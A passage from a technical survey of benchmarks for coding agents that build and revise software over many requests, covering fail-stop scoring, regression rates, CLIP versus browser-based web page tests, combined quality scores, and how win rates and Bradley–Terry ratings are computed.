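EvoWeb repeats earlier tests, so it can count regressions and later fixes separately. Of the repeated tests, 5.2% of those that had passed no longer passed fully, and 21.0% of those that had failed now passed, even though the agent had received no test results in between. Some of these changes come from inconsistent judging, and each request repeats only one old test.

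Checking old features before finishing a request seems to prevent most forgetting. In AceCoder, a method by Wu and colleagues, a browser agent compares each draft of the website with all the instructions so far, and the model uses the agent's critique to rewrite the site. GPT-4o's forgetting rate fell from 21.4% to 0.4%, and its pass rate rose from 56.0% to 65.3%. When the agent checked only the newest instruction, the forgetting rate was still 16.1%. Smaller models' pass rates improved less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's forgetting rate fell from 28.2% to −1.2%, but its pass rate rose by only 1.7 points, to 25.4%.

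### Web-Bench, StaminaBench and SlopCodeBench

*Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applied fail-stop scoring to web projects before EvoCode-Bench appeared. It has 50 projects with 20 dependent tasks each. If the agent fails a task, it sees the error message and gets one retry, and a second failure ends the run. The benchmark's "pass@1" is the share of tasks passed before the first failed attempt, and "pass@2" is the share passed before the first failed retry. An agent that first fails at task 6, passes on the retry, and then fails both attempts at task 16 has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@2 of 75%.

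These scores differ from the usual pass@k scores, which assume separate attempts without feedback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best pass@1 at the time, 25.1%, or about five tasks per project. Xu and colleagues used the best of five samples, so this figure is higher than an ordinary run would produce.

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the sequence to 100 change requests after an initial build. The agent writes a server that stores and returns records, and each request combines five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new kind of record. A program generates the requests' tests from a formal description of the server, which makes such long sequences practical. The score is the number of turns the agent passes before the first failure it doesn't repair.

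Without feedback, the best of the seven open models, GLM-5, lasted an average of 6.2 turns out of 101. The same model lasted 1.8 turns in OpenHands, so the harness again mattered a great deal. When the benchmark returned the test results and allowed retries, agents lasted up to 12 times as long, with most of the benefit coming from the first three to five attempts at a turn. A fail-stop score without retries is therefore a poor predictor of how long an agent would last with a user who reports errors.

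*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent continue after a failure. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages, called checkpoints, and the agent learns nothing about its test results. Each checkpoint is scored by three standards. The strict standard requires all tests to pass, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated standard leaves out the earlier tests, and the core standard includes only tests of behavior that the new specification explicitly describes. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict score of the 15 models, solving 14.8% of checkpoints by that standard, 28.1% by the isolated standard and 66.8% by the core standard. No agent solved every checkpoint of any problem.

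SlopCodeBench also measures code quality. The share of the program's complexity found in a few overly complicated functions rose in 77% of runs, and the share of wordy or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline in quality. These problems don't affect test scores until they cause a failure.

### What happens after an unnoticed mistake

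Of these benchmarks, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tests the newest models. It always continues to the next request, even if the agent's work fails. It has 280 sequences of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent gets each request in a fresh conversation, works on the code left from the previous request, and is never told whether its work passed. Each model attempted every sequence eight times.

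The main score is the average share of sequences in which the final code passes every hidden test. A stricter score also requires the code for each request to pass when the agent submits it, without breaking any earlier test. The table also gives the share of sequences in which the agent broke a passing test at least once, even if it later fixed the problem.

| Model | Correct at the end (%) | Correct throughout (%) | At least one regression (%) |
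|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 22.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 | 50.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 38.7 | 35.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 40.9 | 30.1 |

GPT-6 Astra had more sequences correct at the end than GLM-5.3-Flash but completed fewer without a mistake, although both differences are small. For all ten models, 10 to 15% of sequences were correct at the end despite an earlier failure or regression. Pure fail-stop scoring would have ended these sequences early.

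Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether agents struggle because their own earlier code is poor. They gave agents the same request on two codebases that had passed all tests so far, one written by the project's developers and the other by the agent. Across eleven models, the success rate on the agent's own code ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. This is relevant to EvoCode-Bench because fail-stop scoring lets an agent proceed only from code that has passed its tests. The gap between SR and MT@4 may therefore come more from mistakes adding up, and from the zeros for requests the agent never saw, than from badly structured code. This remains an inference, since the two benchmarks used different tasks and mostly different models. But for most of the models in Cuadron and Gupta's study, the untidiness that SlopCodeBench measures doesn't seem to have lowered success rates much within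 20 requests.

When the code contained an unnoticed mistake, however, the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request did on the developers' code. Agents rarely found the mistake themselves, and only 14% to 33% of failed tests ever passed again.

*FeatureArc* found a much larger difference. Its agents also continue without learning their results, but every stage of a task extends the same feature. Agents passed the tests for new behavior in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Part of this 48-point difference arises because a feature that is hard at one stage is probably hard at the next. Unlike Cuadron and Gupta's, this comparison doesn't correct for that. The closer connection between stages probably accounts for some of the rest. For example, a wrong weekend rate will spoil an invoice that depends on the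 price, but not a page of directions to the guest house.

The pooled success rate in *FeatureArc* fell from 62.7% for the first stage to 28.5% for the complete feature. Even Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. Mistakes carried over from earlier stages were far more common than new damage to earlier behavior. They were present in 72.9% of failed later stages, while agents broke earlier behavior in only 3.3% of features whose new behavior worked. Agents did not notice the earlier mistake in 94.9% of stages that followed a failure.

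When Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work, the average share of sequences that were correct at the end rose from 51% to 59%. But regressions affected an additional 3 to 9% of sequences, because the agent didn't know what to fix and sometimes broke something else.

### The case for and against fail-stop scoring

Shen and colleagues chose fail-stop scoring because the first failure is easy to interpret. Until then, the software met every current requirement, and the failed tests show which one the agent missed or broke. A later failure might come from the new request, the earlier mistake or a poor attempt to repair it. They also considered inserting the reference solution after a failure and letting the agent continue, but rejected this for the main score because the agent would be working from code it hadn't written.

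Stopping early also saves money. The multi-request runs in EvoCode-Bench used 24.4 billion tokens even with this rule. Knowing the time until the first mistake is useful for someone who wants to hand over a series of jobs without checking them.

The main objection to fail-stop scoring is that it doesn't measure recovery. An agent that would have fixed the weekend rate at the next request gets the same score as one that would never have fixed it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing recovery separately. That is reasonable, but a ranking based on MT@4 alone then leaves out an ability that matters in any long project and clearly differs between models. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 30.1% of newly failing tests at the next request without any message, compared with 7.9% for Kimi K3.

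Fail-stop scoring also magnifies errors in the tests. Suppose the tests wrongly reject correct work on 2% of requests, independently of one another. A flawless agent would score 98% on average if each request counted separately, but only 81% over a 20-request fail-stop sequence, because each wrong rejection also removes credit for every later request. A bad test on the first request does the most harm. Later requests also provide little evidence about weaker agents, which seldom reach them.

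SR partly makes up for this by testing every request, but each test starts from a correct codebase. It therefore can't show how an agent behaves after its own mistake, which requires continuing the run. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) combines the two approaches by scoring the same pieces of work twice, once on the agent's own accumulated code, including any mistakes, and once from a correct snapshot.

Running every request and recording the cumulative test results after each one also lets anyone calculate the fail-stop score later, by ignoring everything after the first failure. A run that stopped at the second request has no results for the third, so it can't be used to score the full sequence. BOBA-Bench already keeps a full record. EvoWeb runs every request too, but it repeats only one earlier test each time. Where the budget allows, a full record seems the better choice, with the fail-stop score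 reported as one of several results.

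## Scoring web pages by image similarity and by browser tests

ColBench scores its frontend task by image similarity, which takes little compute and is repeatable but measures only appearance. The browser tests in FronTalk and EvoWeb also check buttons, forms and menus, but each verdict depends on a series of decisions by a model.

### From two screenshots to one number

ColBench uses CLIP similarity to compare a screenshot of the agent's page with one of the reference page. The scoring program renders both pages in a browser and shrinks the screenshots to the size CLIP accepts. CLIP then computes a vector for each screenshot, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

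ColBench's version of CLIP produces 512 numbers per image, but the arithmetic is the same with two. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each has a length of 5. Their cosine is therefore 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, compared with 1 for two identical screenshots.

Training CLIP on millions of internet images paired with text moved each image's vector toward the vector of its description. *UICopilot* (2025) explains that the vectors therefore capture what an image is about. Two screenshots of hotel booking pages can score well even if few of their pixels match. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would heavily penalize a page whose content sits slightly too low.

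Zhou and colleagues call CLIP similarity the best measure found in earlier work on frontend design. They cite *Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models could reproduce 484 real web pages from screenshots. Si and colleagues compared screenshots of the original and reproduced pages rather than their code, because very different code can produce the same page and a small change in the code can alter a page's appearance considerably. They masked the text in both screenshots before computing CLIP similarity.

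However, *Design2Code* doesn't single out CLIP as the best measure. It uses CLIP for overall appearance, plus four measures that compare blocks of text on the two pages:

- Block-match is the share of the total block area, on both pages together, that has a counterpart on the other page. If the agent reproduces 80% of the reference's blocks at the right size and fills the remaining space with invented ones, the score is 160/200 = 0.8.
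- Position measures how far each matched block is from its correct place. A price that sits 30% of the page's width too far to the right and 10% of its height too low scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
- The text and color scores compare the wording and text color of matched blocks.

Si and colleagues also asked people which of two generated pages looked more like the reference, and fitted a statistical model to predict the answers from the five measures. Position and block-match had the largest weights (0.76 and 0.74), followed by CLIP (0.49). The model correctly predicted 79.9% of held-out judgments. Because the measures overlap, the weights don't show how well each would predict on its own, but they suggest that people notice differences in content and layout that CLIP misses. CLIP was a practical choice for ColBench, which needed a single score that took little compute for thousands of training runs.

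### What CLIP similarity overlooks

Small text is nearly invisible to CLIP. The version used in ColBench accepts 224-by-224-pixel images, so a 1,280-pixel-wide screenshot shrinks to about a sixth of its width. Letters 16 pixels high become less than 3 pixels high, so a room price of 100 euros looks much like one of 180.

A screenshot also captures a page in only one state, so it can't show whether the calendar opens or what message appears after a user enters an impossible date. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to benchmarks that rely on visual similarity.

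CLIP similarity has a narrow useful range, even as a measure of appearance. Across all the models and methods in *Design2Code*, it ranged only from 78.4 to 90.4, while block-match ranged from 12.3 to 93.0. The table gives results for models given only the screenshot and an instruction to reproduce it.

| Model | Block-match | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 80.2 | 84.4 |
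| LLaVA 1.6-7B | 50.4 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 39.7 | 84.5 |

Gemini's block-match score was twice DeepSeek's, but their CLIP scores were almost the same. In another example, a model's revision restored a page's missing text, which raised the block-match score from 0.48 to 1.00 but the CLIP score only from 0.87 to 0.91.

A small difference in CLIP similarity can correspond to a small difference in human ratings, even when a model judge's scores differ widely. In *FullFront* (2025), two models had average CLIP scores of 0.74 and 0.69. Human raters gave them 7.0 and 6.0, while a model judge gave them 5.0 and 2.0.

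ColBench's frontend scores also fall in a narrow range. The multi-turn agents averaged between 72.4 and 78.1 for similarity, where 100 is identical. Agents that wrote a page from the opening description alone, with no feedback, scored 61.8 to 70.2. Much of the score comes from producing any plausible page on the right subject, so a score of 70 doesn't mean the agent got 70% of the design right.

The single-turn scores are also a poor measure of ability. Llama-3.1-70B scored slightly lower than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B (61.8 versus 63.1), although the larger model's success rate on single-turn backend tasks was more than twice as high.

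A generated page can be better than the reference. When Si and colleagues showed people the original pages next to GPT-4V's versions without saying which was which, people thought GPT-4V's page was better designed in 64% of cases.

### From a requirement to a browser test

A browser test consists of something to do or look for on the page and an expected outcome, both based on a requirement. A browser agent operates the page and decides whether the result matches the expected outcome.

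One dialogue in FronTalk is about a personal blog called "Shifting the Balance". The first request includes a comment section, and the second asks for a "Like" button on every comment and reply. The second request has three tests. Every comment and reply must have a visible "Like" button, each must show a counter, and clicking the button must raise the counter by one.

The browser agent, which runs on GPT-4o, receives a screenshot with a number on every element it can operate, along with a list of those elements and their text. It replies with one action, such as clicking element 4, and receives a new screenshot. *WebUIProof* (2026) describes a similar loop of planning, action and observation.

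To test the counter, the agent might open a post from the homepage, scroll to the comments, write one if there are none, and click "Like". One tool lets it crop the counter from screenshots taken before and after the click and view the two side by side. If the counter has gone from 0 to 1, the agent answers "PASS". Many of FronTalk's tests concern design, such as whether a button changes color when the mouse passes over it, so another tool lets the agent inspect an animation frame by frame.

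The agent's instructions are to explore the site thoroughly before concluding that a feature is missing, and not to fail a page because its articles or photographs are placeholders. The agent can still miss a feature that exists. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), a testing agent had to click a calculator's "add" button. It searched the page for the text "Add" and found nothing, because the button was labeled "+". FronTalk's agent is less likely to make this mistake because it chooses from numbered elements in a screenshot.

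The designers also decide how finely to divide a request into tests. If the "Like" buttons and counters are visible but clicking does nothing, the page passes two of FronTalk's three tests, but it would fail a single test that covered all three conditions. A program in *From Runnable to Shippable* wrote its own tests for the websites in WebGen-Bench. It averaged 23.5 tests per site, compared with the benchmark's 6.4, but still missed 11% of the benchmark's tests. Two sets of tests can therefore produce different pass rates for the same websites and browser agent.

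### WebGen-Bench

EvoWeb takes its test procedure from *WebGen-Bench*, which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed for websites built from a single request. The benchmark has 101 requests and 647 tests. Forty doctoral students in computer science devised web applications and listed the requirements for each, and GPT-4o turned these lists into requests. The requests leave out technical details because they are meant to come from people who can't program. GPT-4o also drafted the tests, which two doctoral students revised independently before resolving their disagreements.

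A browser agent running on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B answers "YES", "PARTIAL" or "NO" for each test. If it reaches its limit on actions, it has to decide from what it has seen so far. A partial pass earns half credit, so the score, in the notation of *WebGrader* (2026), is

$$\frac{N_{\text{yes}}+0.5\,N_{\text{partial}}}{647}.$$

An agent with 300 full passes and 100 partial ones scores 54.1%, the same as one with 350 full passes and no partial ones. The formula pools all the tests, so a website with 11 tests counts almost three times as much as one with four.

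Lu and colleagues estimate that checking one agent's websites by hand would take about 10.8 hours and cost $378, which is a reason to use a browser agent instead. GPT-4o separately rates each site's appearance from 1 to 5. In May 2025, DeepSeek-R1 in the Bolt.diy harness had the highest test score of any model without special training, 27.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest appearance rating, 3.0.

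Lu and colleagues selected 600 training examples only by the appearance of the finished sites. Training on these examples raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's test score from 9.5% to 38.2%. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to produce a site that loads at all, since the researchers observed that smaller models often failed to follow Bolt.diy's output format.

Models have improved greatly since then. *WebViSE* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 58.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 56.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 46.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding four randomly chosen descriptions of website design techniques to the prompt lowered Claude Opus 5's score to 50.7%, while adding relevant ones raised it to 60.1%.

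On Cookie-Bench, another benchmark in the same paper, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.8 out of 100 for functionality. Cookie-Bench's evaluator plans its own interactions and then grades the site as a whole, while WebGen-Bench checks a fixed list of requirements. The tasks also differ, so the two scores are compatible. A functionality score of 97.8 does not mean that 97.8% of requirements were met.

### FronTalk's tests and scores

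FronTalk's 100 dialogues contain 1,000 requests and 3,676 tests. To find realistic subjects, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize 10,000 real web pages, grouped the summaries by topic and picked one site by hand from each of the 100 largest groups. GPT-4o then wrote the requests and the tests.

The researchers went through every test to make sure it was clear, checkable and free of invented details. They deleted 66 and edited 2,783, or about three quarters of the total. A second annotator reviewed 224 tests before and after this work and found that the share of valid ones rose from 90.1% to 94.7%. If the sample is representative, almost 200 faulty tests remain.

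The pass rate comes from the website as it stands after the tenth request. If request $k$ has $n_k$ tests and the final website passes $q_k$ of them, the pass rate is

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{10}q_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{10}n_k}.$$

A typical website has about 37 tests, so passing 28 of them gives a pass rate of 76%. Each test is either passed or failed, so a "Like" counter that worked after the second request but disappeared during the eighth earns no credit.

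Wu and colleagues tested 20 models and also gave each one all ten requests in a single message. The table shows some of the results for written requests.

| Model | All requests at once (%) | Ten turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.3 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 56.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0 | 24.7 |
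| GLM-4.1V | 36.6 | 18.2 |

Thirteen of the 20 models did worse over ten turns, and seven did better. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't describe current ones. But the contrast between Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much the conversation's format can affect a ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score with a single message, but lost 32 points over ten turns. Part of the drop comes from forgetting. The model's forgetting rate was 22.8%, so without forgetting its pass rate would have been about 45.5/(1 − 0.228) ≈ 59%. The rest comes from requests it never fulfilled. It did well on new requests early in the dialogues and much worse on later ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this decline to the length of the conversation, which can exceed 100,000 tokens.

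They tested this explanation on 12 dialogues by lowering the limit on each reply from 30,000 tokens to 10,000. The lower limit cut off 88% of the model's replies, yet the model's pass rate rose from 42.0% to 47.8%. That supports the explanation, but most of the gap remained, since the model passed 76.1% of the tests for the same dialogues with a single message. The cut-off replies may have hidden a larger benefit from the shorter conversation, or something else may have caused much of the drop from the single-message pass rate.

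Claude Sonnet 4 also passed more tests when the user drew requests instead of writing them (59.3%), although the drawings conveyed less of what the user wanted. The 45.5% is therefore a poor measure of how well the model could build websites.

Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 18 points over ten turns. It forgot little and handled long conversations well, so it could benefit from working on about four requirements at a time instead of 37. Wu and colleagues explain improvement over several turns this way for models in general, but they didn't test the explanation separately for Gemini.

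### Combining several qualities in one score

A website can pass all its tests and still be ugly or tiresome to use. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores visual aesthetics, usability and agreement with the user's request separately, then combines the results. The benchmark has 369 real requests from an internal website at the Chinese company Tencent where people compare models. Half of the requests are no longer than 105 characters. Three language models wrote lists of criteria for each request, one of the models merged the lists by majority vote, and people checked the results. This produced 5,088 criteria for function, content and appearance.

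Liu and colleagues separate exploring a website from scoring it. When a browser agent works through a checklist, a failed item can mean the feature is missing or the agent couldn't find it. In WebCraftBench, the exploring agent doesn't see the criteria and tries to use as much of the site as it can within 100 steps. The benchmark tracks which parts of the site's code have run. If three steps in a row reach no new code, another model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try next. On Claude Opus 5's websites, these suggestions raised the median share of functions executed from 91.9% to 94.3%.

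Model judges then score the recorded evidence. For aesthetics and usability, one model lists strengths, another lists defects, and a third weighs both and scores the site from 0 to 5. The third model scores the site five times. The benchmark drops the highest and lowest scores, averages the other three and multiplies by 20. For example, scores of 3, 3.5, 3.5, 4 and 5 become 73.3 out of 100. For agreement with the request, a judge decides whether the site meets each criterion and must cite evidence from the recording.

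Models' average scores vary more on some qualities than on others, and the quality with the largest spread would dominate a plain average. Liu and colleagues therefore standardize the scores. If $\bar{x}_{m,j}$ is model $m$'s average score for quality $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score across all 17 models, the standardized score is

$$z_{m,j}=\frac{\bar{x}_{m,j}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

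If the models average 60 points for usability with a standard deviation of 5, a model with 65 points gets +1. Aesthetics, usability and agreement with the request each count for a third of the total. The third for agreement is divided equally among function, content and appearance.

| Model | Aesthetics | Usability | Agreement with request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.43 | +1.76 | +0.79 | +1.33 |
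| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.24 | +0.85 | +0.14 | +1.08 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +0.79 | +1.09 | +1.03 | +0.97 |
| Kimi K3 | +0.59 | +1.03 | +1.28 | +0.97 |
| MiniMax-M3 | −0.32 | −1.44 | −2.49 | −1.42 |

Claude Opus 5 ranks first overall and for usability, GPT-5.6 Sol makes the best-looking sites, and Kimi K3 follows requests most closely. MiniMax-M3's sites look nearly average but are the hardest to use. Across individual websites, aesthetics and usability correlate at only 0.36, which is further evidence that a screenshot doesn't reliably show how well a site works.

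GPT-5.6 Sol's second place depends heavily on the weights. If aesthetics, usability, function, content and appearance each counted for a fifth of the total, it would fall to seventh, and Kimi K3 would score almost as high as Claude Opus 5. No set of weights is obviously correct, so the separate scores are more informative than the total.

A model's standardized score also depends on which other models were tested, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. MiniMax-M3's very low scores for agreement with the request increase the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences among the other models on that quality. Recalculating the published scores without MiniMax-M3 brings Kimi K3 level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Other researchers can't easily examine such effects because Tencent hasn't released the requests or the code.

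*EVOGENUI-BENCH* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has 150 tasks in which a user asks for an interactive page and then for four revisions. After every turn, a model judge scores the page's presentation, whether it does what the user has asked for so far, and whether the agent's description of its work matches the page. The turn passes only if all three scores are at least 4 out of 5.

This rule prevents a high score on one quality from making up for a low score on another. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 built a simulator for controlling a drone in the wind. The page looked excellent, but its results stayed the same whatever settings the browser agent entered. It scored 5 for presentation, 3 for function and 4 for the description, so it failed despite an average of 4.

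A third of the tasks mainly involve presenting information, a third need working interaction within the page, and a third connect the page to outside data. For each group, the table gives the percentage of turns passed and the percentage of tasks in which all five turns passed.

| Model | Presentation | Interaction | Outside data | All turns | Complete tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 61.2 | 74.9 | 37.3 |
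| GPT-5.5 | 44.8 | 77.6 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 21.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.0 | 56.0 | 21.2 | 51.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.0 | 46.8 | 25.2 | 44.0 | 7.3 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better than GPT-5.5 on presentation, but GPT-5.5 did much better on the other two groups. The overall figures don't show this, or how much the groups themselves differ. A turn has an average of 3 hidden requirements in the presentation group and almost 12 in the group with outside data, which is one reason the tasks with outside data are harder.

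### Checking the data behind a page

A test that only looks for a confirmation message will pass even if the booking form shows the message without saving the booking. To catch this, a browser agent can follow a longer workflow, such as making a booking, reloading the page and checking that the dates are no longer available. *Vision2Web* uses workflow-based checks for tasks that range from static pages to complete websites with a backend.

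The reload matters because a page can keep a booking in the browser's memory and display it correctly until someone closes or refreshes the page. A booking can also survive a reload without reaching the server, if the page saved it only in that guest's browser. Opening the owner's page in a separate browser would show whether the server had received it.

In EvoGenUI-Bench tasks that use outside data, the page has to read and change the data through 6 to 22 predefined operations, and the benchmark records every call and the resulting state. The judge can therefore compare the page with the stored data and see, for example, if the page reports a reservation that isn't in the data.

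One of these tasks was a scheduling board for a film festival. Claude Opus 4.7's page had all the requested controls and scored 5 for presentation. But whenever the browser agent tried to reserve a time slot, the page sent the wrong codes and the system refused the request. After 17 actions, the agent had not reserved any slots. The logs showed the cause, which wasn't visible in a screenshot.

Peng and colleagues also tested how much the judge relies on each kind of evidence, using 240 turns, half of which deserved to pass. The judge was right 87.5% of the time with all the evidence, 78.3% without the screenshot, and 55.0% without the record of the browser agent's actions, which is barely better than guessing.

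The outside data comes from simulated services that always respond the same way. This makes the results repeatable, but the tests don't cover slow connections, expired logins or outages. A page that passes could still fail when a real payment provider takes ten seconds to respond.

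## How pairwise win rates are computed

A win rate is the share of paired comparisons that one agent wins. It is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent, the rule for picking the winner of each pair, and how ties are counted. For example, an agent's booking pages for a guest house might win 80% of comparisons against a weak model's pages but 30% against a strong model's. The result could also depend on the rule, since the guest house's owner might prefer one page when the other scores higher on CLIP similarity.

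### Counting ties

Suppose the owner compares two agents' pages on 40 tasks. One agent wins 20 comparisons and loses 8, and the other 12 are ties because the owner can't choose between the pages. There are three common ways to calculate an agent's win rate from its $W$ wins, $T$ ties and $L$ losses.

| Treatment of ties | Formula | Agent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as nothing | $W/(W+T+L)$ | 50% | 20% |
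| Count as half a win | $(W+T/2)/(W+T+L)$ | 65% | 35% |
| Dropped | $W/(W+L)$ | 71% | 29% |

If ties count as zero, the agent's 50% win rate looks like an even contest, although the agent won two and a half times as often as its opponent. The other two formulas always give 50% when wins and losses are equal, but dropping ties can exaggerate a small difference. An agent that ties on 98 tasks and wins the other two has a win rate of 100% if ties are dropped and 51% if each tie counts as half a win. Counting each tie as half a win is the best default for a single number, but publishing the wins, ties and losses separately lets readers calculate all three rates.

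Ties are common when people compare web apps. WebDev Arena, which Arena launched in December 2024, let people enter a request, try the apps that two anonymous models built, and vote for the better one. Ties made up 26% of the votes. Most of these were "both bad" votes, which made up 18% of all votes and were often cast because the apps had crashed or failed to build. Arena counted ties as half a win when it calculated win rates for different types of website, so two models that tied with broken apps got as much credit as two that tied with excellent ones.

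### Comparing every agent with the same opponent

ColBench compares the agent's pages with those GPT-4o made in dialogue with the simulated user, and the page with the higher CLIP similarity to the reference wins. Two different pages almost never have exactly the same similarity, so how ties are counted hardly matters.

Zhou and colleagues added the win rate because they considered it easier to interpret than average cosine similarity. It is easier to interpret, but it can hide differences that the average shows. Without dialogue, o1-mini and GPT-4o both had a win rate of 23.8%, although o1-mini's average similarity was higher (70.2 versus 68.6).

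FronTalk uses a win rate to measure usability, meaning how easily a newcomer can learn to use a website. One language model simulates a first-time visitor by exploring the pages, generating tasks to do there and attempting them. A second model compares the records of the visits to two websites and selects the one that gave the visitor a better experience.

The opponents are a fixed set of reference websites, which GPT-4o built after receiving all ten requests in a single message. Wu and colleagues released these websites with their evaluation code so that other researchers can use the same opponents. A score of 50% means that an agent's websites are, on the whole, as usable as the reference websites. GPT-4o scored 55.0% when it received the requests over ten turns, so the longer conversation made its websites only slightly more usable.

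The published usability scores come in steps of 0.25 percentage points. A single win-or-lose verdict on each of the 100 websites would give whole percentages, so each score probably combines several verdicts per website, perhaps with ties counted as half.

The table compares usability with the share of FronTalk's tests passed, both for written requests over ten turns.

| Model | Tests passed (%) | Usability win rate (%) |
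|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.6 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.5 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| GLM-4.1V | 18.2 | 41.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 passed fewer tests than GPT-4o but scored higher on usability. This is possible because the visitor doesn't know what the owner requested. If the owner asked for discount codes and the agent left them out, the browser tests would count that as a failure, but the visitor may never think to look for them.

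A fixed opponent lets researchers add a new agent without rerunning the old ones. But the opponent becomes too easy to beat as models improve. Once most new agents win 95% or more of their comparisons with GPT-4o, the win rate does little to distinguish them.

### How the baseline can reverse a ranking

A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win or loss, so the choice of baseline can determine which agent looks better. Suppose a formula scores pages from 0 to 1, and the baseline scores 0.50 on each of five tasks.

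| Task | Baseline | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.346 | 0.60 |
| Win rate against baseline | | 60% | 40% |

Agent A has the higher win rate, but Agent B has the higher mean and beats Agent A on four of the five tasks.

With a baseline that always scores 0.30, Agent A would still win 60% of its comparisons, but Agent B would win all of them. With a baseline of 0.60, Agent A would win none and Agent B would win 40%. Agent A has the higher win rate only if the baseline scores between 0.40 and 0.51. Comparing two agents' pages directly is therefore a safer way to tell which agent is better than comparing their win rates against a third agent.

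### From many pairs to one rating

Direct comparison becomes impractical with many agents, because 90 models form 4,005 pairs. Arena's leaderboards therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single rating and predicts the result of any pair from the difference between their ratings. On the scale familiar from chess, where ratings are called Elo scores, the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

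$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. Only the differences matter, so adding 500 points to every rating would change none of the predictions.

The fitted ratings are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. They maximize the sum of $\log P$ for the observed winner over all votes. In the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents it faced equals its real number of wins. A model therefore gets more credit for beating strong opponents. For example, if one model has only been compared with an opponent rated 1500 and wins 50% of the time, its rating is 1500. If another has only been compared with an opponent rated 1300 and wins 64% of the time, its rating is 1400, although its win rate is higher. The ratings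 also predict that the first model would beat the second 64% of the time, although the two have never been compared.

Arena explains that its ratings can use all the votes together, regardless of their order, because a language model stays the same. Chess ratings change after each game because players improve or decline.

Bradley–Terry has no separate outcome for a tie, so the treatment of ties also changes the ratings. For the agent with 20 wins, 12 ties and 8 losses, counting each tie as half a win gives a lead of 108 points, while dropping the ties gives a lead of 159.

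The same formula can rate individual websites instead of models. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, trained a model to predict which of two websites people would prefer. For each website, it computes a score $r$ from the user's prompt, the code and a recording of an agent using the site. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})}},$$

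which is small when the preferred website has a much higher score than the other.

### When preferences don't fit one ranking

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X beats Z even more often. Real preferences can instead form a cycle. In the five-task example, Agent A beats the baseline on 60% of tasks, the baseline beats Agent B on 60%, and Agent B beats Agent A on 80%, so no set of ratings can reproduce all three results.

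The fitted ratings are then a compromise that depends on how often each pair is compared. With 100 votes on each pair in these proportions, Agent B's rating is 47 points above the baseline and Agent A's is 47 points below it. These ratings predict that Agent A beats the baseline 43% of the time, but it actually wins 60%. If only 10 votes compare the two agents directly and the other two pairs are unchanged, Agent A moves to 41 points above the baseline and Agent B to 41 points below. The ranking reverses even though no one's preferences have changed. Readers can see the circular preferences in a table of win rates for each pair, but not in a single column of ratings.

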